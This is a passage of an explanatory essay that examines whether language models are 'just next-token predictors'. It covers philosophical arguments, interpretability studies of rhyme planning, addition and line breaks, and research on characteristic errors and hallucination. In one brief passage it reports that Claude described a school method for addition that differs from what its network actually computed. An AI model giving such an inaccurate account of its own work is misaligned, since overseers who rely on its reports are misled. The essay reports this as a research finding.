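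Even a selected-effect account gives little support to the process claim, because parts have functions of their own. Natural selection favors whatever helps organisms leave descendants, but a kidney's function is to filter blood, which is how kidneys helped their owners survive and reproduce. Similarly, if part of a base model lowered the loss by tracking whom "she" refers to, its function is to track that person. If another part lowered the loss by adding digits, its function is to add. Someone who thinks training history determines function should therefore expect the network's parts to have many functions other than prediction.

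### Shanahan's "engineering fact"

"Next-token predictor" can also describe how a model operates, regardless of how it was trained. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), a paper on how language models pick up causal structure from text, still calls next-token prediction the core idea of systems like ChatGPT. The best-known philosophical defense of this usage is *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024), by Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London. Shanahan asks whether a model that solves new reasoning problems must be doing more than "just" next-token prediction, and replies that it is "an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does".

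Shanahan gives three example prompts: an unfinished sentence about the first person to walk on the Moon, "Twinkle, twinkle", and one about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring. In each case, Shanahan writes, the user is really asking which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of public English text. Neil Armstrong's walk is a fact about the world, Frodo's return is a fact about a novel, and the little star is only a line in a rhyme. These differences matter to users, but the model's basic task is the same in all three cases.

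In Shanahan's view, RLHF changes this account very little, because the result is still a model of the distribution of tokens in human language, only "slightly skewed". Shanahan imagines a politician named Boris Frump, whom half the public adores and half despises. A base model might be equally likely to complete "Boris Frump is a" with praise or a crude insult. If raters favor neutral answers, a tuned model will instead write something like "a well-known politician". The model now predicts the most likely words among those raters would approve of. Shanahan adds that one can think of the tuned model as a base model trained on extra text from raters and users.

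Shanahan's treatment of RLHF is the weakest part of the paper. The word "slightly" does not fit the later measurements by Li and colleagues, whose tuned models had become worse at predicting every kind of human text tested. The comparison with extra training text rules nothing out, because one can imagine a body of text to match any set of probabilities. Shanahan was also writing before developers did much reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which does not depend on raters' approval.

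Shanahan does not infer what a model does from how it was trained, though. The paper includes a thought experiment in which developers train a model from scratch with RLHF alone, using an astronomical number of raters over geological amounts of time. At first the model writes random tokens. Raters reward the occasional "he said" or "the cat", then longer phrases, and eventually whole sentences, until the model is about as capable as one trained in the normal way. Shanahan concludes that the nature of the finished model matters more than the process that made it. The claim about next-token prediction is therefore about what models do now, and pointing out that developers have changed the training does not answer it.

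A calculator program could read "17 + 25 =", add the numbers, and give the token "4" a probability of 1, then read the text with "4" added and give "2" a probability of 1. If it turns any sequence of tokens into a distribution over the next one, it meets the formal definition of a language model that Liu gives to mathematicians. If "next-token predictor" refers only to this format, it applies to the calculator and can't be a reason to deny that a system does arithmetic. If the phrase means that the probabilities are forecasts of human writing, the claim is stronger but fits base models much better than assistants, so neither meaning supports calling an assistant "just" a next-token predictor.

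The calculator is also a counterexample to one of Shanahan's stronger claims, that no mechanism a model uses to predict words can in itself be sensitive to whether those words are true. The calculator's mechanism is sensitive to whether a sum is right, although it has no contact with the outside world. Shanahan's claim is more persuasive for facts that nobody can work out by calculation, such as which country lies south of Rwanda.

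Some readers took "Talking About Large Language Models" to mean that assistants are only next-token predictors and so cannot have beliefs. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejected that reading and regretted some of the wording. The original paper says that many tasks that demand intelligence "can be reduced to" next-token prediction, and Shanahan would now replace "reduced to" with "cast as". The paper was about when it is appropriate to use words like "belief". According to Storrs-Fox, in *'How To Think About Large Language Models' with Professor Murray Shanahan*, Shanahan likewise began a talk at Oxford with the different levels at which one can describe a model. Many people who quote the "engineering fact" about next-token prediction are therefore using it to support an argument that Shanahan does not accept.

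### Play-Doh and WD-40

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, treat Shanahan's original wording as a clear statement of the view they oppose. They argue that someone who says a model is "just" predicting tokens could go further and say it is just crunching numbers, since everything inside it is linear algebra. They think that would go too far, because training adjusted the numbers in order to predict tokens. But if the purpose of training makes a model more than a number cruncher, then later training for another purpose can make it more than a next-token predictor.

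They support this with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started playing with it, the manufacturer sold it as a toy and improved it as one by adding colors and molds, so it is now a toy. WD-40 was designed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company does not seem to have altered the main product for that purpose, so the authors call it "just a water displacer". Assistants are like Play-Doh, because developers have altered the weights to make the models better at answering questions and giving advice.

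The verdict on WD-40 is debatable. On Cummins's account, WD-40 is a lubricant in any hinge that it loosens, and some selected-effect accounts would agree. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 1994 that a trait's function is the effect that explains why selection has recently maintained it. If WD-40 is still on sale largely because people buy it to loosen hinges, then lubricating is one of its functions, even if the formula has never changed. This doesn't affect the verdict on assistants, because their developers have changed both the use and the weights. But it matters for a base model that someone prompts with examples to make it translate. Only the use has changed in that case, so the paper's argument would still class the model as just a next-token predictor.

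Even if history fixes function, the longest part of that history doesn't necessarily determine it. Penguins inherited most of their wing structure from birds that flew, but later selection reshaped the wings for swimming, which is now their function. So defenders of the slogan can't show that an assistant is mainly a predictor by pointing out that most of its history is pretraining, even when that is true, as it is for DeepSeek's R1 measured in processor time. An assistant could still have prediction as one of several functions. InstructGPT probably did, since its last training stage included a next-token term. That would justify "next-token predictor" as a partial description, but not "just a next-token predictor".

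Function also determines what counts as a failure. A base model must sometimes repeat a common misconception to predict accurately what people write, but an assistant that often repeats it is a poor assistant.

### Genes and organisms

Another argument, from Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, also applies to base models. A system trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice both predict tokens, but that doesn't explain why the first can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but can't explain how to whisk an egg. The difference comes from the training text, as a defender of the slogan could reply. But that explanation relies on what each system learned, and "next-token prediction" adds nothing to it.

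The paper compares the slogan to the gene's-eye view of evolution, made famous by George Williams and Richard Dawkins, in which natural selection acts only on genes. The paper argues that this view misses too much. For example, some genes spread by making extra copies of themselves while damaging the genome they belong to, and a biologist has to consider selection on both the gene and the genome to understand this conflict. The philosopher David Hull distinguished replicators, the units that organisms copy and pass on, from interactors, the units that live, compete and die as wholes. Evolutionary explanations need both. The paper argues that next-token prediction similarly explains how a model assembles a paragraph, but not the organization that makes the paragraph a sensible answer.

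They also point to a formal link between reinforcement learning and natural selection. In a simple model of selection, the share of a population with some trait changes like this:

new share = old share × fitness of the trait / average fitness

The ideal solution for preference training has the same form, with answers in place of traits, probabilities in place of shares, and exp(reward/β) in place of fitness. In the earlier example about the president in 1880, one "generation" raised the right answer's probability from 0.05 to 0.56. This likeness makes it reasonable to apply selected-effect accounts to assistants, which tend to answer questions because earlier answers earned rewards.

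The link is looser for pretraining, which the paper also treats as a kind of reinforcement. In the paper's simple learning model, the learner tries a response at random and becomes more likely to repeat it if it succeeds. In pretraining, the network doesn't try anything, and the training program makes the true token more probable regardless of which token the network would have chosen. The biological question is also less settled than the paper suggests, because the gene's-eye view still has defenders.

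They conclude that language models are next-token predictors and also "token network mapping devices", meaning that the models have learned a large web of relations among tokens. A defender of the slogan could accept this and say that the model uses the web to predict. The two sides would then agree about the facts, but the defender would have given up the process claim, because the learned web is part of what goes on inside the network besides the final prediction.

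### Explanations that compete and explanations that don't

Concluding that a system cannot reason because it predicts tokens is what Millière and Buckner call the Redescription Fallacy, unless there is evidence that a system of that kind must lack the ability. Such evidence sometimes exists. A table that records only how often one word follows another cannot be used to track whether a bracket opened 50 words ago is still open, because its predictions depend only on the previous word. That limit comes from the table's design, not from the goal of predicting the next word, which it shares with language models. Theorists have also proved limits on what a transformer, the type of network behind current assistants, can compute in a single pass. Those limits come from the network's fixed number of layers, and a model can avoid many of them by writing out intermediate steps.

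In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine arguments that use facts about a model's training or workings to explain away its apparent mind. They sort the arguments by the facts used and by whether the conclusion is that a mental explanation is unnecessary or impossible.

| The argument relies on | A mental explanation is unnecessary | A mental explanation is impossible |
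|---|---|---|
| How developers trained the model | It reports experiences because its training text contained people's reports of theirs | It cannot understand language because it did not learn by communicating with other speakers |
| How the model works | Its apparent beliefs are only successful next-token predictions | It cannot feel pain because multiplying matrices does not involve a body |

An argument that a mental explanation is unnecessary must show, among other things, that accepting the alternative explanation requires rejecting the mental one. Often it doesn't. For example, a neuroscientist can explain a person's movement in terms of nerve cells without denying that the person wanted a drink. Someone who thinks that token prediction rules out belief has to explain why the activity of nerve cells doesn't rule it out too.

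Explanations from training often fail this test as well. "Next-token prediction on broad data" covers many tasks, though it sounds like one simple task. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and predicting the conclusion of an argument about Socrates is a logic task. Training on such text might not teach a model to reason, but it gives no reason to think that the model can't have learned to. An explanation from training does compete with the explanation that a model has feelings when the model describes them. Its training text is full of people describing their feelings, which plausibly explains why it can produce similar descriptions without having any.

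The other test is whether the debunking explanation, that the model was trained to predict tokens, is better. It is usually simpler, because it doesn't require a mind. One reply is that it may also explain very little. In the Sally-Anne test, for example, Sally hides a marble, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the subject has to say where Sally will look. If a model passes because it can represent other people's beliefs, it should pass related tests too. If all we know is that it was trained to predict tokens, it could pass or fail them. On this view, even the prediction that small changes to the story will make the model fail depends on an added assumption, that the model relies on superficial patterns.

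This is right about the bare phrase "trained to predict the next token", but not about every explanation from training. Amanda Askell explained that GPT-3 would speak as Sarah or as Bob because its training text came from many different people. Her explanation was informative without assuming anything about superficial patterns.

Any argument that a mental explanation is impossible needs a premise about what the mental state requires, and Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet supply one with confidence. Theorists disagree, for example, about whether consciousness requires a body. Bender and her co-authors argued in the "stochastic parrots" paper that a language model's text is not grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind, because its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. *Deflating Deflationism* replies that RLHF trains a model against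 an estimate of human preferences, which plausibly teaches it something about its readers. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the paper doesn't test it.

### Piper's reply and Alexander's

People often confuse two replies to the slogan. Kelsey Piper's main reply, in The Argument, is that developers have changed the training. This disputes the first premise, but the slogan could still be true of base models such as GPT-2, which Piper calls a pure text-predictor. The blogger Scott Alexander saw commenters object that the later training only adds layers to a machine that still runs on next-token prediction. He replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) that the training objective never described how the machine works. If he is right, this applies to base models too.

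A finding that post-training changes a model very little would weaken Piper's reply but not Alexander's. But Alexander also says that the processes inside a model probably amount to a model of the world, and evidence that a network only looked up stored phrases would refute that claim.

Alexander compares AI training with evolution. Natural selection shaped human brains by favoring survival and reproduction, but people solving a math problem think about the math, not about sex or how a good grade might eventually help them have children. A monk can even use his brain to take a vow of celibacy. Similarly, next-token prediction shaped a language model, but the model need not answer a question by calculating which tokens usually appear together. As an example, Alexander cites a study that found Claude uses an elaborate geometric calculation to predict where a line of text will break.

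Alexander admits that this comparison mixes up two levels. Evolution corresponds to the AI companies, which design learning systems to make a profit, while next-token prediction corresponds to how an individual brain learns. Alexander explains that learning with predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts itself when the prediction is wrong. Alexander calls this a very close but not exact analogue of next-token prediction, and keeps the comparison with evolution because it is easier to teach.

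The basic point holds despite this flaw. A process that selects for one result can produce a system that achieves it by other means, and evolution is a good example whichever level it belongs to. But evolution may exaggerate how much the means are likely to differ from the result selected for. It acts on genes, which build a brain that then learns for decades, whereas a training program directly adjusts the weights that do the calculating, after each batch of text. The monk also lives in conditions very different from those in which human brains evolved, while a base model continuing a web page is doing almost exactly what it did in training.

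Alexander needs predictive coding for a stronger claim, that people are next-sense-datum predictors on the same levels where AI is a next-token predictor. Predictive coding is an influential theory of the brain, but it is not an established fact about all of the brain's learning. It is also a theory of what the brain does at every moment, including while it solves a math problem. If it is true, prediction is part of human thinking as well as of the learning that shaped it. A language model in use, by contrast, never compares its predictions with a true next token or adjusts its weights. So predictive coding doesn't provide a clean human example of a training objective that is absent from the process. The fact that people don't feel as if they are predicting doesn't show that prediction is absent, because they can't observe most of what their brains do.

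These problems do not undermine Alexander's argument against the slogan, because it depends only on the distinction between what training rewards and how the trained system works. The claim that what goes on inside an AI looks like "good, normal thinking" needs separate evidence.

### What remains open

Refuting an argument does not show that its conclusion is false. In the comments at Astral Codex Ten, one reader said Alexander had argued in his post that language models are basically as intelligent as people. Another replied that he had argued only that "it's just a next token predictor" doesn't settle whether they are intelligent or conscious.

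Some reasons to doubt that assistants have beliefs or understanding do not depend on the slogan. Shanahan is cautious about the word "belief" because people learn to use it of creatures that can check things. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can walk over and look, but a simple chatbot cannot. This reason does not involve the training objective, and it weakens as developers give assistants cameras, web search and places to run code. Shanahan thinks the word then becomes more appropriate.

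Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues also defend what they call modest inflationism. They think people's readiness to ascribe beliefs and desires to assistants is some evidence for doing so, as long as "belief" means something undemanding, such as an internal state that represents a fact and influences behavior in the right way. They advise much more caution about consciousness. Someone could reject these views and still agree with them that the debunking arguments fail.

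Good answers alone would not settle the matter. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, whose programmers had stored a sensible reply to everything anyone might say to it. It would converse as well as a person, but most philosophers think it would not be intelligent, because it would only be looking up its replies. Millière and Buckner suggest starting by assuming that language models are Blockheads and asking what evidence would refute this. They argue that a model's architecture, size, training data and learning objective are often not enough to decide such questions. Testing a model on new problems helps, because a lookup table can contain only what someone has put into it. But researchers also have to examine what a trained network represents and computes.

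## What happens inside the network when it chooses a word

Claude learns its methods for answering questions during training. Anthropic's developers do not program these methods and do not understand most of them, according to the company's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Researchers have worked out a few, which can be used to test the process claim, that predicting the next word is all that happens inside the network. The claim is false if the network also works out something else, such as the last word of a line it has not yet written, and uses that to choose the current word.

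### Finding features and changing them

A transformer holds a long list of numbers, called activations, at each token position and updates the list in every layer. Components called attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and artificial neurons process the information at each position. A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so examining neurons one at a time explains little.

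In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues got around this by training a second network to imitate the neurons' output. The second network uses units called "features", only a few of which are active at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active at each token. The researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most and checking which tokens it makes more probable. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the output.

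These calculations describe the imitation, so the researchers test their conclusions on Claude itself by suppressing some features or adding others. In one test from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), features for Texas were active when Claude completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". Replacing the Texas features would not have changed the answer if they had played no role in it.

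### A rhyme chosen before the line

Anthropic's studies of rhyme, addition and line breaks all used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small assistant the company released in October 2024. In the rhyme study, Lindsey and colleagues gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them. The researchers had expected the network to improvise, writing most of the line and then choosing a last word that rhymed and made sense.

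Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made Claude end with "habit" instead, and the middle of the line changed to suit the new ending. The "rabbit" features had been promoting features for comparisons, which made the word "like" more probable. In a sample of 25 other poems, the researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green", and Claude ended its line with the added word 70 percent of the time. For example, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, Claude had written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which leads naturally to its last word even though it doesn't rhyme.

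This is better evidence of planning than Li and colleagues' future-token probes, because when the researchers changed the supposed plan, the text changed too. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not always plan, or the method may have missed some features.

The network works out something besides the next word, even if it represents "rabbit" only to help it predict "like", as a defender of the process claim could say.

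### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add two-digit numbers without writing out any steps. Ameisen and colleagues traced how it completes "calc: 36+59=" and found two main calculations running in parallel. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other works only on the final digits, using a memorized table in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Later features combine the two results to get the correct answer, 95, which is the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

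Suppressing the features for a first number ending in 6 changed Claude's answer to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 plus 9. Suppressing the features for the 9 produced 91, although 92 would fit the same pattern, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. In another test, suppressing the rough estimates did not change the final-digit calculation, which supports the idea that the two processes are largely separate.

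When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, which differs from what they had found inside the network. They suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. The network's memorized table resembles what many people use for single digits, but the rest of its calculation differs from the usual written method. The tracing is therefore evidence that Claude calculates the sum, but not that it does so as a person would.

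The same features are also active in text that does not look like arithmetic. In one example, Claude had to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, within a list of academic citations. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active, and when the researchers replaced it with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The network therefore used addition even when continuing a list of citations, a task that closely resembles autocomplete.

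### Where to break a line

Many documents, such as old emails and court rulings, have line breaks at a fixed width. To predict the next token in these documents, a model has to predict the breaks as well as the words. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude does this. Scott Alexander cited this study in his defense of language models.

The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude was predicting the line breaks correctly with high probability at every width. This is harder than it sounds, because the network receives tokens, not characters, and isn't given the width. If the line so far has i characters and the width is k, the model should predict a line break when the next word needs more than the remaining k − i characters.

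The network represents the number of characters so far in the current line as a position on a curve, which lies mostly within six dimensions of the activations. It represents the line width on a similar curve. Attention heads then compare the two positions.

A simplified version shows why a curve is useful. Suppose that the curve is part of a circle of radius 1, and that the network stores each number n at an angle of a × n, where a is a small constant. An attention head compares two points by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the products, which gives the cosine of the angle between them. If the head first rotates the point for i forward by the angle for some offset d, the result is:

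match = cos(a × (k − i − d))

The match is highest when exactly d characters remain. If the network stored i and k as plain numbers, their product would keep growing instead of peaking near the end of the line. The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate it this way. Each head has a different offset, and the network needs several because one head alone gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. Later layers combine the number of characters left with the length of the likely next word.

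In one test, the current line had 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum", which would not fit. The researchers replaced the network's internal count with its average activations for other counts, and this changed whether Claude predicted a line break. When they deleted the six dimensions that hold the count, Claude became much worse at predicting line breaks, but its predictions of other tokens barely changed. They also found strings of characters, which they call visual illusions, that disrupt the counting.

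Here the task is to predict the next token, and "autocomplete" describes the result accurately. But the description would be just as accurate if Claude had memorized where lines usually end, and it leaves out the fact that the network counts.

### Planning in base models

Because Claude 3.5 Haiku is an assistant, these experiments do not show whether its methods came from pretraining or from later training. Its method for line breaks probably came from pretraining, because fixed-width text is common in pretraining data, and Gurnee and colleagues write that even tiny pretrained models can do the task. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small network as it learned to predict line breaks at a single width. A counting curve formed at about the time the network's predictions became accurate. Deleting the dimensions that hold the count had no effect early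 in training, but had a growing effect as the curve formed.

For planning, there is a direct comparison. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, including base and tuned versions in nearly every case. They used a simpler intervention, called steering, that does not require training a second network. To steer a model from rhymes with "sing" toward rhymes with "light", they computed:

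steering vector = 1.5 × (average activations for "light" lines − average activations for "sing" lines)

They then added this vector to the model's activations at a single token near the end of the first line. Without steering, Google's Gemma 2 9B finished one couplet with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but with steering it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To check whether a model had prepared for the rhyme while writing a second line, the researchers removed the first line and the second line's final word, then asked the model to complete what was left. In every model, base or tuned, the new last word fit the original rhyme more often than chance. They also tested answers to questions, where steering a model from "eye" toward "heart", for example, made it write "an" less often and "a" more often, although the article comes before the noun. All 23 models showed this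 effect.

Most of the rhyme steering worked only at the last word of the first line, which is weaker evidence of a plan. Changing the network's representation of "sing" is a little like changing the word in the prompt, so a model that improvised its rhymes would respond too. In both the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, however, steering also worked well at the line break, where Lindsey and colleagues had found Claude's planned words.

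So for these models the process claim was false even before instruction tuning or RLHF. Tuned models generally rhymed better and scored higher on measures of planning, which suggests that post-training strengthened an ability that pretraining had produced.

### Different ways to finish a couplet

Two other studies from 2026 found less planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) examined tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. It used a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a later word that both causes the word to appear and shapes the text before it to suit that word.

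The largest of these models met the standard over short distances. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it wrote "an", and a feature for "accountant" was already active. Suppressing such features made the models less likely to choose "an" correctly, and amplifying them fivefold corrected many failures. The two smallest models always wrote "a", the more common article. The base versions did slightly better on this task than the tuned ones, so the ability does not seem to depend on post-training. However, the researchers compared only the answers of the two versions, not their internal features.

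When writing couplets, the Qwen3 models mostly improvised their rhymes. Near the end of the second line, features for an approaching line ending became active and led the attention heads to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. Steering the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models toward a new rhyme succeeded about 40 percent of the time, but the steered line led into the new rhyme no better than the original line did.

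Maar and colleagues included Qwen3 models in their tests, and their result may be compatible with this one. They checked only whether a line favored its rhyme more than chance, and a short phrase such as "in the" before "night" could be enough to pass that test. In the 14-billion-parameter model, Hanna and Ameisen found features that may plan such phrases, but only in a small minority of couplets.

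In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared three families of models, with up to 70 billion parameters, by copying activations from one prompt into another. For example, when they gave a model a line ending in "fright" but inserted activations from the same line ending in "fear", it continued with "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". In Gemma 3 27B, copying the activations at the line break switched the rhyme up to 63 percent of the time, and the researchers traced most of the effect to five attention heads. The 63 percent figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 78 percent.

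In every other model tested, including Llama 3.1 70B, changing the line break had almost no effect. Those models relied on the rhyme word itself throughout. A probe could still read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in the largest model of each family, but only Gemma 3 27B used that information, so a successful probe is not enough to show planning.

Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B both learned to predict the next token in pretraining, and both can write a rhyming couplet, but Gemma uses the line break to do it and Llama, the larger model, does not. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the training objective or the models' sizes.

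Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining might encourage only limited planning because the network always continues from the true text. If it fails to prepare for "accountant", the text supplies "an" anyway. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, which may encourage more planning. Nobody has yet tested this by comparing a model's internal planning before and after reinforcement learning alone.

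### How much the methods miss

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are selected successes, and even in these the method captures only a small part of what the network does. One clear case is enough to refute the claim that the network does nothing but next-word prediction, but how often a model plans or calculates can't be estimated from a handful. The model studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku, is also much weaker than current assistants, which may work differently.

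The imitation network is far from exact. Ameisen and colleagues tested the imitation of a small 18-layer model on prompts where the original predicted the right token without being very confident, and the two networks' top choices matched only half the time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the imitation's error in reproducing the neurons' output was about 22 percent. The researchers correct for these errors when they study a particular prompt, but they can't interpret the corrections. When they garbled the spelling in a request to Claude for malicious code, almost everything they could trace at the garbled words was unexplained error.

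The method also does not explain why each attention head draws on some parts of the text and not others. For example, Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, and it correctly chose B, 1945. The tracing showed that a feature marking the correct option led to "B", but not how the network identified 1945 as correct.

Interventions have a weakness too, because researchers often have to push features well beyond their normal strength to change the output. Ma and Rui note that inserted information could influence a model that does not normally use it at that point. This objection applies less to suppressing a feature that is already active, as with "rabbit", than to adding one from elsewhere.

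### Shallow associations

Some of what researchers have found does look like simple association. In the Dallas example, the model did go through Texas, but it also linked Dallas directly to Austin, and both routes made the answer more probable. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied, so a correct answer does not show which route contributed most.

Association can also cause errors. When Claude is answering as an assistant, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence that this explains why Claude once made up an answer about a researcher's work. The name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the refusal, although Claude could not correctly name a paper by that person.

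Post-training can create associations of this kind. For another experiment, Anthropic had trained a version of the model to have odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Features representing the habit contributed to the answer, but features for ordinary cooking concepts, such as herbs, had the strongest influence, because training had linked them directly to the word "chocolate".

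## What the training history explains and what it does not

Anthropic could explain the odd answer about soup because it knew how it had trained the model. People can also use training history to predict errors that nobody has looked for yet. The best reason to keep mentioning next-token prediction when describing an assistant is that it leads to some characteristic errors.

### Errors that next-word training predicts

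McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked what mistakes to expect from a system trained to predict the next word of internet text. ("Autoregression" means predicting each item in a sequence from the items before it.) They borrowed this approach from biology and cognitive science. Clark's nutcracker, for example, buries thousands of seeds and must find them months later, so one would expect it to have good spatial memory, and it does better on memory tests than scrub jays, which depend less on buried seeds. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) places this approach at Marr's computational level, which concerns what a system computes rather than how it does so.

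The argument uses Bayes' rule. Given an input, a text predictor should favor the output for which this product is largest:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is as text. If the task is to decode a cipher, only one message fits, so the second factor should make no difference. But a network that has learned the cipher imperfectly also gives some probability to messages that nearly fit, and the second factor then favors the more common ones.

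One of the coded sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" Suppose that, by the network's estimate, the coded letters fit "owl" 100 times better than "own", but "own" is 1,000 times more common at the end of such a sentence. The network will then favor "own" by ten to one. GPT-4 did write "own". McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network's errors should look as if it performed this calculation, not that it actually does.

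They predicted that models would do worse when the correct answer is unlikely text, and also when the task is rare on the internet, even if the rare task is no harder. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. These are some of GPT-4's scores:

| Task | Likely or common version | Score | Unlikely or rare version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Ordinary sentence | 51% | Jumbled words | 13% |
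| Reverse a list of words | Ordinary sentence | 97% | Jumbled words | 53% |
| Swap "a", "an" and "the" with the word before | Ordinary sentence | 83% | Jumbled words | 2% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |
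| Sort numbers | Ascending order | 82% | Descending order | 80% |

Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but it mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4's scores on the sorting tasks differed between alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but not between ascending and descending order.

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of sentences when the shift was one place and 76 percent when it was three, but only 2 percent when it was two. A person who could decode shifts of one and three could also decode a shift of two. Shifts of one, three and 13 are the most common online, and GPT-4 scored below 3 percent on all the others. When it could not decode a sentence, it sometimes wrote a famous passage instead. For example, it turned a coded sentence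 about a university professor into the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

In the counting test, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters but also answered 30 when there were 29. Its accuracy depended more on how often a number appears in web text than on how large the number is. Both models did much better on common numbers than on rarer neighboring numbers with the same average size.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed these effects even though they were assistants, so post-training had not removed them. However, doing worse on rare tasks is not specific to next-word prediction, since almost any learner does better at what it has practiced more. Most people would also find it harder to sort words in reverse alphabetical order. The preference for likely answers is a more distinctive trace of pretraining, because it depends on having learned how common different texts are. McCoy and colleagues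 say that such tasks are harder for language models, not impossible.

### The same tests on a reasoning model

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering.

The gap between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared with o1, which scored 100 percent on acronyms from first letters and 99.9 percent on acronyms from second letters. A gap returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking o1 to sort words that all began with "i".

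o1 was still more accurate when the answer was likely. On the cipher, it scored 92 percent when the answer was most likely and 47 percent when it was least likely. It was far more accurate than GPT-4 in both cases, but the gap between them was slightly larger, at 45 percentage points against 38 for GPT-4. o1 also tended to write more hidden reasoning when the answer was unlikely. It wrote more on two of the rare tasks as well, even though it was almost always right on them, which suggests that they were still harder for it.

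McCoy and colleagues concluded that a full account of a model has to consider every kind of training it has had. Reinforcement learning explains why o1 was good at step-by-step tasks, and pretraining explains why it still favored likely text. They could not see o1's reasoning, so they could not tell whether this bias arose as it wrote each step or as it chose between lines of reasoning. To counter the bias, they suggested letting a model run code, which many assistants can now do. The o1 preview is two years old, so its scores are a poor guide to the size of the bias in current assistants.

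### Why models state falsehoods

In May 2025, researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such errors to both pretraining and post-training.

Suppose every document in the pretraining data is accurate. Text about someone's birthday usually gives a date and rarely says the writer doesn't know it. A model that has learned to match such text will therefore give a date, even for a person whose birthday it could not have learned. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the date will usually be wrong.

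Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks, writing statements and judging whether a given statement is valid. They prove that for a base model:

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgment rate − (number of valid answers / number of possible errors) − δ

The misjudgment rate is how often the model's own probabilities would misclassify a statement drawn from an even mixture of valid statements and errors. The fraction is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with the 364 wrong birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which the pretraining loss pushes toward zero. If the model cannot separate true birthdays from false ones, its misjudgment rate is near one half, and nearly all the birthdays it gives are wrong.

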